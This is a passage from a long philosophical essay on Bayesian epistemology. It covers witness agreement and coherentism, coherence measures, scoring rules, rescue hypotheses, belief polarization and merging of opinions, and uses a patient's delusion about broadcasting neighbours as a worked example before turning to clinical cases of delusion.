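Even slight credibility changes this. Suppose a witness affirms A with probability r = 0.6 if A is true and q = 0.4 if A is false. The likelihood ratio of her report is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so it multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and n such reports, if independent, multiply the odds by 1.5ⁿ. If A starts at 50 percent, one report raises it to 60 percent, three raise it to 77 percent, and ten raise it to 98 percent.

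BonJour's liars also provide better evidence on this calculation. A witness who lies four times out of five will name Smith with probability 0.2 if he is guilty, but only 0.8/9, or about 0.09, if he is innocent. Her report more than doubles the odds that he is guilty, even though it is more likely to be false than true. Agreement among five such witnesses would raise the probability of his guilt from 10 to about 87 percent. But these witnesses are not worthless in Lewis's sense. If they lied every time, their agreement would prove Smith innocent.

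One independent witness's report can help predict another's. With the figures above and a prior probability of 50 percent for A, the chance that the second witness affirms A rises from 50 to 52 percent once the first has done so. Olsson points out that we should expect this when both witnesses have some contact with the facts, which are the only link between independent reports.

### What "no credibility" might mean

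Roche doubts that the theorem tests what BonJour had in mind. It assumes witnesses who are nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth, and Roche thinks it fairer to ask how agreement affects the probability of truth when we have no idea how reliable the witnesses are. If we treat this as an even chance that each witness is a liar or a truth-teller, one report against Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10 to 50 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. After the first report, we have no more reason to believe it than to disbelieve it, which is a natural meaning of "no credibility".

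However, the first report has already multiplied the probability by five, which Lewis would count as credibility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roche's reading is not the standard one. It is also not obvious that ignorance about a witness should mean an even chance. But Roche also replies that although coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, they can still accept that the mere fact that someone believes something makes it more likely to be true.

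Huemer later stopped thinking that his theorem refuted coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he rejects conditional independence as an account of what BonJour meant. The independence requirement was meant to rule out witnesses who copy each other, and a weaker condition does that, namely that once the first witness has accused Smith, the second is more likely to agree if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent. Under this condition, reports that are worthless as evidence individually can together raise the probability that Smith is guilty.

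Suppose each witness accuses Smith half the time whether or not he is guilty. If he is guilty, they either both accuse him or both stay silent. If he is innocent, each decides separately. Both accuse him with probability 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/4 if he is innocent, so their agreement doubles the odds of his guilt. This example also satisfies Lewis's definition of independence, which, as Olsson observed, required the reports to be unconnected only when the claim is false. The definition was therefore too weak to support Lewis's conclusion.

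Unfortunately, if both witnesses stay silent, that also doubles the odds of Smith's guilt. Huemer proved that combining his weaker condition with nonfoundationalism always has a result like this. He therefore replaced nonfoundationalism too, with the requirement that one witness's accusation changes nothing if the other witness doesn't make the same accusation. This avoids the problem, but it concedes a good deal to Lewis. Before we hear the second witness, she may or may not agree with the first. If agreement would raise the probability of guilt and its absence would leave it unchanged, then the first report must already have raised it a little. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, but no longer because of probability theory.

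*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) gives a more natural exception to the theorem, which does not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose the robber dropped an umbrella in one of ten equally likely colours, and the witnesses are again nine times as likely to be liars as truth-tellers. Liars name an innocent suspect and pick a colour at random. One witness who says "Smith, green umbrella" leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 10 percent. If two witnesses say this independently, the probability rises to about 53 percent, because two truth-tellers would always agree on the colour, while two liars would agree only one time in ten.

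This helps explain why detailed agreement is so persuasive. Lewis could answer that each report had some value, because a single one raises the probability that the umbrella was green from 10 to 19 percent. But the example does show that reports with no bearing on a claim individually can support it jointly.

Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, argues that the problem lies in using probability at all. He instead uses Thagard's method, which scores the links between propositions. When there is only one report, the hypothesis that the witness is truthful explains it as well as the hypothesis that she is misleading, so both score 2. Poston takes this to mean that the report doesn't change one's confidence in A. When several witnesses agree and no contact between them has been observed, the method favours the hypothesis that they are truthful.

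His result depends on how he interprets the tie. If it is equally acceptable to suppose that the witness is truthful or misleading, her report would seem to make Smith's guilt about as likely as not, up from 10 percent. Poston's single witness may therefore have the kind of credibility that Roche's has. The method doesn't account for how probable A was before anyone spoke, so it can't distinguish between the two witnesses.

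### Coherence as a number

The theorem about worthless reports leaves open whether more coherence makes a set of credible reports more probable. To answer this, one has to measure coherence. Two of the best-known measures apply to any two claims A and B:

- Overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)
- Shogenji's measure = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

David Glass and Olsson each proposed the overlap measure, which is the share of the cases covered by at least one claim that both cover. Shogenji's is the number of times likelier the claims are to be true together than they would be if they were unrelated. With ten equally likely suspects, they give these results:

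| What the two witnesses say | Overlap | Shogenji |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Smith | 1 | 10 |
| Both say Smith, Jones or Brown | 1 | 3.3 |
| One says Smith or Jones, the other Smith or Brown | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| One says Smith, the other Jones | 0 | 0 |

The measures disagree about the first two rows. Olsson suggests that overlap measures how far the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's measure reflects how striking their agreement is. If a third witness also names Smith, the overlap stays at 1 but Shogenji's measure rises to 100. Philosophers have proposed many other measures.

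A measure of coherence is truth conducive if a more coherent set of claims is always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence can't be truth conducive, because adding a claim can often make a set more coherent but can't make it more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin, but the three claims together are less probable than the first two alone.

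Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that we should ask how probable the claims are given that people have reported them. Rick's report makes Jane's and Carl's more believable, and in some cases the larger set of reported claims is more likely to be true than the smaller one. So coherence might still be truth-conducive for reports.

### What the impossibility results prove

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that, even in favourable circumstances, no measure of coherence guarantees that a set of reported claims at least as coherent as another is also at least as likely to be true. They assumed that the reports are conditionally independent, and that each is credible but not certain to be true. When comparing two sets, they held fixed the reliability of the witnesses and the prior probability that all the claims in a set are true. Their proof covers measures of coherence that depend only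 on the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

Which of two sets of reports is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. Suppose there are ten suspects, numbered 1 to 10, who are equally likely to be guilty. A detective reads a list of suspects to each of three witnesses and asks whether the criminal is on it, and all three say yes.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First witness's list | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
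| Second witness's list | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Third witness's list | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Overlap | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Shogenji's measure | 3.7 | 1.25 |
| Probability that all three are right, weak witnesses | 21% | 19% |
| Probability that all three are right, good witnesses | 75% | 83% |

Weak witnesses say yes to a correct list with probability 0.6 and to a wrong one with probability 0.4. For good witnesses, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In both sets, only suspect 1 is on all three lists, so the prior probability that all three witnesses are right is 10 percent.

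With good witnesses, the main danger is that just one of them has made a mistake. Three suspects in X could be guilty if only one witness were wrong, compared with one suspect in Y, so Y is more probable. With weak witnesses, several mistakes are quite likely. X then has the advantage that six of its suspects are on no list, so any of them could be guilty only if all three witnesses were wrong. A measure that depends only on the lists has to rank X and Y the same way however reliable the witnesses are, so it will be wrong either for the good witnesses or for the weak ones.

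Olsson's 2005 theorem concerns two witnesses who both report A and who may or may not be reliable. He fixed the initial probability that they are reliable and let the prior probability of A vary. He called a measure of coherence informative if its value for such a pair of reports can change with the probabilities. Shogenji's measure is informative because it scores agreement on one suspect higher than agreement on a group of three. Olsson proved that, for any informative measure, there is some initial probability of reliability at which a more coherent case is less probable than a less coherent one, so no informative measure is truth conducive.

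This theorem does not apply to the overlap measure because that measure gives every such pair a score of 1. But Olsson had already found a different fault in it. If two people say that a die landed on one, their reports have an overlap of 1. If 99 people say so and another says that it landed on one or two, the overlap falls to 0.5, although anyone would be more confident in the hundred reports than in the two.

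Both theorems are compatible with greater coherence usually going with greater probability. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that it does for almost all the coherence measures that philosophers take seriously. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann still say that coherence increases our confidence, other things being equal, when the information comes from independent and partially reliable sources.

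Huemer thinks the theorems hold too little fixed. He would compare two sets only if each claim in one had the same prior probability as the corresponding claim in the other. That would rule out comparing X with Y, because each list in X has a 30 percent chance of including the criminal, while the lists in Y have chances of 40, 40 and 50 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed makes coherence truth conducive by definition.

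He also denies that coherence depends only on what people report. If two witnesses independently say A, their reports seem to cohere, but if one witness says A twice, those reports don't, even though the content is the same. Whether agreement is evidence therefore depends partly on where the reports came from.

### When witnesses make the same mistake

In practice, one often can't be sure whether reports are independent. Suppose again that each witness affirms A with probability r = 0.6 if it is true and q = 0.4 if it is false. But now there is a chance c = 0.2 that all the reports repeat a single draw, perhaps because one witness spoke first and the others copied her. The likelihood ratio for n unanimous reports is then

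[cr + (1 − c)rⁿ] / [cq + (1 − c)qⁿ]

The top line is the probability of n matching reports if A is true, and the bottom line is the probability if A is false. In each, the first term covers copying, where one draw decides everything, and the second covers independent reports. If A starts at 50 percent, the results are:

| Unanimous reports | Ratio if surely independent | Ratio with a 20% chance of copying | Probability that they copied |
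|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.23 | 47% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.07 | 74% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 1.56 | 98% |

Ten witnesses who agree are therefore weaker evidence for A than three. Even if A is true, ten independent witnesses will all affirm it only about 6 times in 1,000, while witnesses who copy always agree. Unanimity among ten is strong evidence of copying, and copied reports together are only as strong as one report. The later witnesses weaken the case for A only by making it more likely that the first three copied one another too. If we knew that no one had copied, every extra report would strengthen the case.

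A dissenter can make the case for A stronger. If nine witnesses affirm A and one denies it, they can't all have repeated the same draw, so we can treat them as independent, and the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. Even a split of six to four gives 2.25, which is higher than the 1.56 from unanimity. This assumes that copying is perfect. If copied reports sometimes contain errors, a lone dissenter is weaker evidence that the witnesses are independent.

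Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. Based on experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one about 13 percent of the time. They also supposed that a few line-ups are so biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, that witnesses pick him 90 percent of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased and the suspect starts with a 50 percent chance of being guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that chance to 95 percent. If only 1 in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three.

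In Gunn and colleagues' line-up model, the probability of guilt eventually falls back to 50 percent, because a biased line-up provides no evidence. In the copying example it falls back only to 60 percent, because one real report remains. Gunn and colleagues also consider failures that make a test worse without making it useless. In those cases, the probability of the right answer falls at first but then rises again, because a very large number of poor measurements can together still provide strong evidence.

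They connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a court called the Sanhedrin acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict him. The court had 23 members for ordinary capital cases. In the line-up model, if 23 witnesses all identified the same suspect, the probability that he was guilty would be barely above 50 percent.

The case of Adolf Beck shows how serious the mistake can be. According to Victoria University of Wellington's *PhD helps us understand juror decision making and wrongful convictions* (2021), 22 women who had been defrauded in London viewed line-ups of 15 men, and all of them identified Beck. The judge called the evidence of identity "absolutely overwhelming", and Beck spent five years in prison for crimes he had not committed. At the 52 percent rate in Gunn and colleagues' model, 22 independent witnesses would all identify even a guilty man only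 about once in 1.8 million cases. At the 90 percent rate for a biased line-up, they would do so about one time in ten, so the unanimous identification should have made everyone suspicious of the line-ups.

The clinician has to consider the same possibility about the flat. If the patient's hearing aid is picking up the induction loop, the visitors and the recorder all missed the signal for the same reason. One more visitor who wore a hearing aid might therefore be more help than ten who didn't.

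## How evidence moves two coherent systems, and when it fails to

Suppose the patient is 90 percent sure that the neighbours broadcast into the flat, and the clinician is 5 percent sure. Both obey the axioms of probability, so neither can show by arithmetic alone that the other has made a mistake, but one of them must be much closer to the truth. An accuracy score can measure how much closer, and can also be used to calculate how accurate each of them should expect to be.

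### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A person's penalty is the squared difference between that number and the probability they gave, and penalties for several claims are added together. If nobody is broadcasting, the patient's penalty is 0.9² = 0.81 and the clinician's is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the neighbours are broadcasting, the patient's is 0.1² = 0.01 and the clinician's is 0.95², or about 0.90.

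Squaring the distance gives people a reason to state their probabilities honestly. If the penalty were the plain distance, the patient would expect a penalty of 0.18 for stating his real probability of 0.9, but only 0.10 for claiming to be certain. With the squared distance, he expects 0.09 for stating his real probability and 0.10 for claiming to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if people always expect their lowest penalty from stating the probability they hold.

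Under a proper rule, incoherent probabilities have a fault that a person can find without knowing any of the facts. Recall the incoherent patient who was 60 percent sure that the neighbours broadcast and 80 percent sure that they broadcast and tampered with the recorder. He would have done better to give both claims 70 percent:

| What is really the case | Penalty for 60% and 80% | Penalty for 70% and 70% |
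|---|---|---|
| They broadcast and tampered | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| They broadcast but did not tamper | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| They do not broadcast | 1.00 | 0.98 |

One forecast dominates another if it does better whatever the facts are. The two probabilities here are the coordinates of a point in a square. Three of the square's corners represent the three possible truths, and the coherent pairs of probabilities fill the triangle between them. The point (0.6, 0.8) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest point in the triangle is (0.7, 0.7). Moving from an outside point to the nearest point in the triangle shortens the distance to all three of the triangle's corners. The Brier penalty is the squared distance to the true corner, so (0.7, 0.7) dominates (0.6, 0.8).

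In the 1970s, Bruno de Finetti showed that under squared penalties, for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast dominates it, and no forecast dominates a coherent one. One forecast dominates another if it gets a smaller penalty whatever happens. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce argued that this result gives people a reason to obey the axioms of probability that does not depend on betting. The older argument was that a bookmaker could sell an incoherent person a set of bets that was bound to lose. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved de Finetti's result for every continuous proper scoring rule.

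The second half of the theorem follows from the definition of "proper". Someone with coherent probabilities expects a higher penalty from any forecast other than her own. She couldn't expect that if the other forecast did at least as well in every possible case. So if two people have different coherent probabilities, neither forecast dominates the other, and the argument against the man with probabilities of 60 and 80 percent doesn't work against the patient with a probability of 90 percent.

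Incoherence may also add very little to a forecaster's penalty, as little as 0.02 in the table. If the neighbours do broadcast and tamper, the incoherent patient's penalty is 0.20, while a coherent clinician who gave the two claims 5 and 2 percent has a penalty of 1.86. The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast beats the patient's, but not that the clinician's does.

### Each expects to be the more accurate

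By the patient's probabilities, his expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and the clinician's is 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.0025, or about 0.81. By the clinician's probabilities, her expected penalty is about 0.05 and his is about 0.77.

In general, someone whose probability for a claim is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

from a person who gives it probability x. The second term is zero for oneself and positive for anyone who disagrees. It is also the same in both directions, so the patient and the clinician each expect the other to do worse by exactly (0.9 − 0.05)², or about 0.72. The clinician expects a smaller penalty for herself than the patient does for himself, but only because she is surer. A man who was absolutely certain of the broadcasts would expect a penalty of zero.

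These expectations can't help a third person choose between the two, because they would be the same whether the neighbours were guilty or innocent. They quantify Schoenfield's observation that people trust their own standards. Finding out who is more accurate requires evidence about the neighbours.

### Three silent nights

Olsson (2018), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, states the usual rule for updating on evidence, called conditionalisation. A person who learns some evidence should set the new probability of a hypothesis equal to its old probability given that evidence.

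Suppose the patient and the clinician agree on how the recorder works. If nobody broadcasts, it stays silent. If the neighbours broadcast and the recorder is sound, it stays silent on one night in 20, at random, perhaps because they take a night off. With a sound recorder, a silent night is therefore 20 times as likely if the neighbours don't broadcast as if they do, so it divides the odds that they broadcast by 20.

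The patient starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour. After one silent night they are 9 to 20, after two 9 to 400, and after three 9 to 8,000, which is a probability of about 0.001. The clinician's odds fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 152,000. The patient's odds are still 171 times the clinician's, as they were at the start, because they agree about the evidence and so each silent night divides both their odds by 20. But the difference hardly matters once both think the broadcasts very unlikely.

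As he becomes less confident that somebody is broadcasting, he becomes more confident that nobody is. That is not quite the clinician's view, because the hearing aid would explain three silent nights just as well as a hallucination would.

The clinician also takes a risk by agreeing that the recorder will certainly stay silent if nobody broadcasts. If it picked up a voice even once, she would have to become certain that the broadcasts are real. She would be wiser to leave some probability that a passing radio or a hoax could produce a voice, although that would also be a rescue hypothesis.

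### A floor under the belief

Now suppose the patient thinks that if the neighbours are broadcasting, there is a 10 percent chance that they disabled the recorder at the start, so that it will be silent every night. He begins with three possibilities:

- They broadcast and disabled the recorder: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.
- They broadcast and the recorder is sound: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- They do not broadcast: 0.10.

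Each silent night multiplies the middle figure by 0.05 and leaves the other two alone, because both predicted silence with certainty. After n nights, the probability of broadcasts is

(0.09 + 0.81 × 0.05ⁿ) / (0.09 + 0.81 × 0.05ⁿ + 0.10)

As n grows, this approaches 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and it can never go lower.

| Silent nights | No allowance for tampering | 10% chance of tampering |
|---|---|---|
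| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.479 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.474 |
| 10 | Under one in a trillion | 0.474 |

For a person who starts with probability p and gives tampering a chance t if there are broadcasts, the floor is pt / (pt + 1 − p). Silence from this recorder, however long, can reduce the odds of broadcasts by at most a factor of 1/t, here 10. The patient's probability that the neighbours disabled the recorder rises from 9 to 47 percent. The clinician might take this growing suspicion as a sign that the patient has stopped reasoning, although the patient has followed the rule exactly.

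The floor exists because a single act of tampering would keep the recorder silent every night. If the neighbours instead had to tamper with it again each night, with a 10 percent chance of succeeding, three silent nights would lower the patient's confidence to under 3 percent, and further silent nights would lower it more. When one act could have disabled the recorder for good, silent nights after the first few add almost no evidence, much like additional reports from the witnesses who copied one another.

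He needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose he buys a second recorder, seals it himself and trusts it completely. Three silent nights on the new recorder divide his odds by 8,000 again, and his probability falls from 0.47 to about 0.0001.

He could suspect the sealed recorder too, but if he doubts each device separately, his probability that the neighbours broadcast falls quickly. Suppose he gives each new device a separate 10 percent chance of having been disabled if they broadcast. Prolonged silence on one device lowers his probability to 0.47, on two to 0.08 and on three to 0.009. A single sweeping hypothesis lowers it much less. If he starts with a 10 percent chance that broadcasting neighbours could defeat any device, he has to make that unlikely assumption only once, and his probability stays at 0.47 or above however many recorders he buys.

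### Whether a rescue hypothesis is reasonable

The same floor follows from a formula in Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, which takes it from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let h be a central hypothesis, here that the neighbours broadcast, and a an auxiliary hypothesis that connects it to the data, here that the recorder is sound. If the data d rule out h and a together but tell against nothing else, then

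P(h | d) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

With both probabilities on the right at 0.9, this gives 0.09/0.19 again. Someone who started at 50 percent, with the same trust in the recorder, would end at 9 percent. Someone with a strong initial belief will therefore put more of the blame on the recorder. Gershman stresses that this follows directly from the rules of probability and can happen without any wishful thinking.

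Astronomers have used the same strategy with mixed results. The orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory of gravitation until Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams calculated in 1845 that an unseen planet could account for it. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, a year later. Le Verrier then proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

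Nobody could have told the good hypothesis from the bad one by its form, or by how neatly it preserved Newton's theory. In Gershman's analysis, an "ad hoc" hypothesis is simply one that was improbable beforehand but would make the awkward data very likely. Whether to accept it depends on both probabilities.

The floor also depends on the rescue hypothesis predicting the data perfectly. If a disabled recorder stayed silent on only 80 percent of nights, an unbroken silence would slowly count against tampering as well. The patient's confidence would be 32 percent after three nights, 9 percent after ten and 1 percent after twenty. Gershman argues that people tend to favour explanations that leave nothing to chance. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

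That makes the account plausible for people in general, but Gershman admits that nobody has yet tested it properly. Researchers would have to measure people's hypotheses and probabilities independently, then check whether their beliefs change by the predicted amount. In simpler experiments, people usually use both their prior belief and the evidence, but don't combine them exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Gershman concludes that, in practice, one should work on the auxiliary hypotheses before attacking the central one. The sealed recorder does this, and therapists who test patients' beliefs face a similar choice of where to start.

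### Evidence that drives people apart

So far, every silent night has lowered the probability that the patient and the clinician each assign to broadcasts. Evidence can also move two people in opposite directions, and psychologists have often taken this as proof that at least one of them is irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows when both can be rational.

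If the evidence depends only on the hypothesis, and two people agree on how probable the evidence is when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, it must move their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions if the evidence also depends on a third factor they disagree about. In an example from Jern and colleagues, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

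The same thing could happen in the case of the flat. Suppose the caretaker calls, unasked, to say that he has looked around the neighbours' flat and found no equipment. The patient and the clinician agree that the chance of such a call is 20 percent if there are no broadcasts, 2 percent if there are broadcasts and the caretaker is honest, and 80 percent if there are broadcasts and he would cover for the neighbours.

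They disagree only about the caretaker. The patient thinks it 50 percent likely that he would cover for them, and the clinician 5 percent. For the patient, the chance of the call given broadcasts is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41, about twice the 20 percent he would expect without broadcasts, so his confidence that they are real rises from 90 to 95 percent. For the clinician, the chance of the call given broadcasts is about 6 percent, so her confidence falls from 5 to 1.5 percent. Both have followed Bayes' rule, but at most one of them has moved towards the truth.

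Jern and colleagues apply this idea to a famous experiment from 1979, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups came away surer of what they already believed. In one of Jern and colleagues' models, a woman is 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters crime, but she thinks that most experts wrongly disagree and that this bias affects their studies. Two conflicting studies are what she would expect if the experts were biased. Her confidence rises from 80 to about 88 percent, while the confidence of a man with the opposite opinions about deterrence and the experts falls from 20 to about 12 percent. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the real participants reasoned like this, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

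They also tested 417 people online. Each participant saw how common four diseases had been among earlier patients with the same symptoms, and judged which of two classes a new patient's disease belonged to. Participants then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result named the most common disease and the other named the rarest, so participants had good reason to dismiss the result naming the rarest and become more confident in their judgment. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent became more confident, compared with 22 percent when the results named only the two classes. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. People seem to follow the rational pattern to some extent, but many don't.

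The same evidence can divide two people even when they start out agreeing about the hypothesis. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give a claim G probabilities of 10 and 90 percent. They agree that a coin is fair and has nothing to do with G. Both therefore give 50 percent to the hypothesis that either the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. When they see the coin land heads, the first drops to 10 percent and the second rises to 90.

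### Agreement in the long run

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when shared evidence should lead people to expect agreement. It concerns two people who watch the same endless sequence of observations and update by conditionalisation. If the first person gives probability zero to every event to which the second does, then the first must give probability 1 to their opinions about the rest of the sequence converging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both must expect this. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain the condition as agreement on what events are possible.

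If both the patient and the clinician allow for a disabled recorder, they meet this condition and the theorem applies. After three silent nights, each is more than 99.9 percent sure that the fourth will be silent. But they still disagree about whether the neighbours are broadcasting. His probability remains near 47 percent, while hers, if she also gives tampering a 10 percent chance, levels off at about half a percent. Nielsen and Stewart state the theorem for opinions about everything in dispute, but they assume that the evidence eventually settles all of it. One recorder can't do that, because a disabled recorder and an absence of broadcasts produce the same silence. This is a small example of the underdetermination that Quine described.

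The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One starts out expecting heads 11 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one percentage point apart, but their probabilities for some claims about the coin's long-run behaviour still differ by 23 points. By the lecture's approximation, reducing that difference to one point would take about 340,000 tosses. Eventual agreement about a coin with a fixed bias follows from a different theorem, but the example shows how slow agreement can be even when evidence is plentiful and neither person distrusts it.

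Another limitation is that "probability 1" refers to the person's own probability. Clark Glymour complained that a related theorem doesn't show that a rational Bayesian will reach the truth, only that rational Bayesians are certain he will. The patient's confidence that he and the clinician will eventually agree likewise comes from his own probabilities, as does his expectation that he is the more accurate.

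Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality requires the condition on priors. A person can fail it over a tiny difference, by giving a probability of one in a million to something another person gives zero, while two people at 1 and 99 percent can satisfy it. They also ask whose probabilities everyone is supposed to match. They prove that under a weaker condition, a person must be certain only that the two will either reach agreement or polarise. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows, however, that predictions about the near future can often converge without Blackwell and Dubins's condition.

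### Where the priors come from

All these calculations start from probabilities that nobody has justified. If the patient may start at 90 percent and the clinician at 5, the alternative systems objection seems to return as a dispute about priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior. Others want further rules, such as a preference for simple hypotheses, but the patient has to accept those rules, as he had to accept Thagard's weights.

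The objection is weaker against the prior for the broadcasts. Even a man who began at a million to one in favour would be down to about 24 percent after five silent nights from a recorder he trusts. The prior for tampering matters more, because further silence from the same recorder can't lower it. Evidence can therefore overcome much disagreement about the world, provided people agree about what could have corrupted the evidence.

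A probability of 0 or 1 is worse still, because no evidence can change it by conditionalisation. Olsson reports that Bayesians usually avoid such probabilities for this kind of claim, partly because being certain would mean being willing to bet everything, including one's life and family, on being right. By that standard, the patient may not be certain of his neighbours' skill with recorders.

The clinician can also ask how he got to 90 percent. Presumably he wasn't sure of the broadcasts before he heard any voices. Suppose he thinks broadcasts by the neighbours would make him a hundred times as likely to hear such voices. To reach 90 percent, he must have started at about 8 percent, which is high for a suspicion about neighbours who had done nothing yet. If he started lower, he must think it even rarer to hear voices when nobody is speaking, and other people's experience is evidence about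 that. He may reply that these neighbours are unlike most, or that he is unlike most people who hear voices. But those are more specific claims, which might be easier to check.

As with the night in the hotel, he should commit himself beforehand, this time by writing down his probabilities. If he gave the sealed recorder no chance of failing and then, after three silent nights, decided that the neighbours must have tampered with it, he would have broken his own rule. The clinician could not make this complaint against a man who had written down from the start a 10 percent chance that broadcasting neighbours could defeat any device. She might think 10 percent absurdly high, but it is consistent with the axioms of probability.

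## What clinical cases show about coherent delusions

The patient with the noisy neighbours is imaginary, and his beliefs fit together because the example requires it. Real delusions could be much less coherent. *On Bizarre and Non-Bizarre Delusions* (Matthews, 2022) quotes the definition in the DSM-5-TR, the current edition of the American psychiatric handbook, which describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A belief can be fixed in this sense whether it fits or contradicts the person's other beliefs.

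### Systems and fragments

Psychiatrists call a delusion systematised if it connects many beliefs around a theme and explains a wide range of events. Daniel Paul Schreber, a German appeal judge who spent thirteen years in asylums, described one in his memoirs. As Porcher recounts in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, Schreber was sure he had a mission to redeem the world. He believed that divine forces were therefore turning him into a woman, so that he could unite with God and give birth to a new race free from original sin. These beliefs are strange, but each gives a reason for the next.

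A patient with a systematised delusion can also treat a clinician's behaviour as evidence for it. In a chapter on delusions in the clinic, Upthegrove describes a patient, Andrew, who had believed for nearly five years that MI5 and the CIA were torturing him by telepathy to train him as a psychic spy. He paid £1,000 for a certificate from a psychic television channel and brought it in as proof. When the staff would neither agree nor disagree with him, he took this as a further sign that the conspiracy was well hidden. If they had agreed, he would presumably have taken that as evidence too.

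Upthegrove's co-author S.A., a trainee clinical psychologist who has had psychosis, recalls believing that she had microphones in her ears. A doctor looked and found none, but she went on believing it. Unlike Andrew, who had a rescue hypothesis to explain the staff's reaction, S.A. mentions no theory about why the doctor saw nothing, so she may have kept her belief without one.

Other delusions are hardly systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a woman who contradicted herself in a single interview, saying that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and that he was a patient in the same hospital as her. People with the Capgras delusion believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife. Some worry about the missing person and still flirt with the supposed impostor. A man who believes that an impostor has replaced his wife,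 but never looks for her, has what philosophers call a circumscribed delusion. It may not contradict his other beliefs, but it has few links to them.

Emil Kraepelin, a founder of modern psychiatry, thought this difference helped with diagnosis. According to *What is Bizarre in Bizarre Delusions* (Cermolacce, Sass and Parnas, 2010), he held that delusions in what we now call schizophrenia could be wholly nonsensical, while those in paranoia were improbable but seldom obviously impossible.

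### Two sets of books

Some patients seem to keep a delusion apart from the rest of their beliefs. In 1911 the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler observed that patients who claimed to be emperors or popes mostly did ordinary chores, and that no patient on his wards who claimed to be a general had ever tried to act like one. He called this double-entry bookkeeping. The psychologist Louis Sass, who revived the idea, thinks such a patient checks everyday beliefs against what other people can observe but suspends those checks for the delusion.

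The superintendent of Schreber's asylum wrote that Schreber regarded his delusions as unassailable truth and as an adequate motive for action. Schreber agreed with the first claim and firmly denied the second. He wrote that his beliefs concerned only God and the beyond, so they could never influence his behavior in worldly matters.

Sass thinks the separation protects the coherence of the patient's thoughts, but splitting a belief system in two makes it less coherent by BonJour's definition. Both could be true, since each part might be coherent on its own even though the two don't agree.

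Some philosophers argue that someone who never acts on a delusion doesn't really believe it, and may only be imagining it. But people can also fail to act on a belief because they are depressed, have lost motivation, or fear being committed to hospital. And many patients do act on their delusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who believed he had a second head on his shoulders, which belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe and then tried to shoot it. Porcher cites a 1993 study in which 77 percent of deluded patients had acted on their delusions in the month before admission. That figure probably overstates how common this is, because people who act on their delusions are more likely to end up in hospital.

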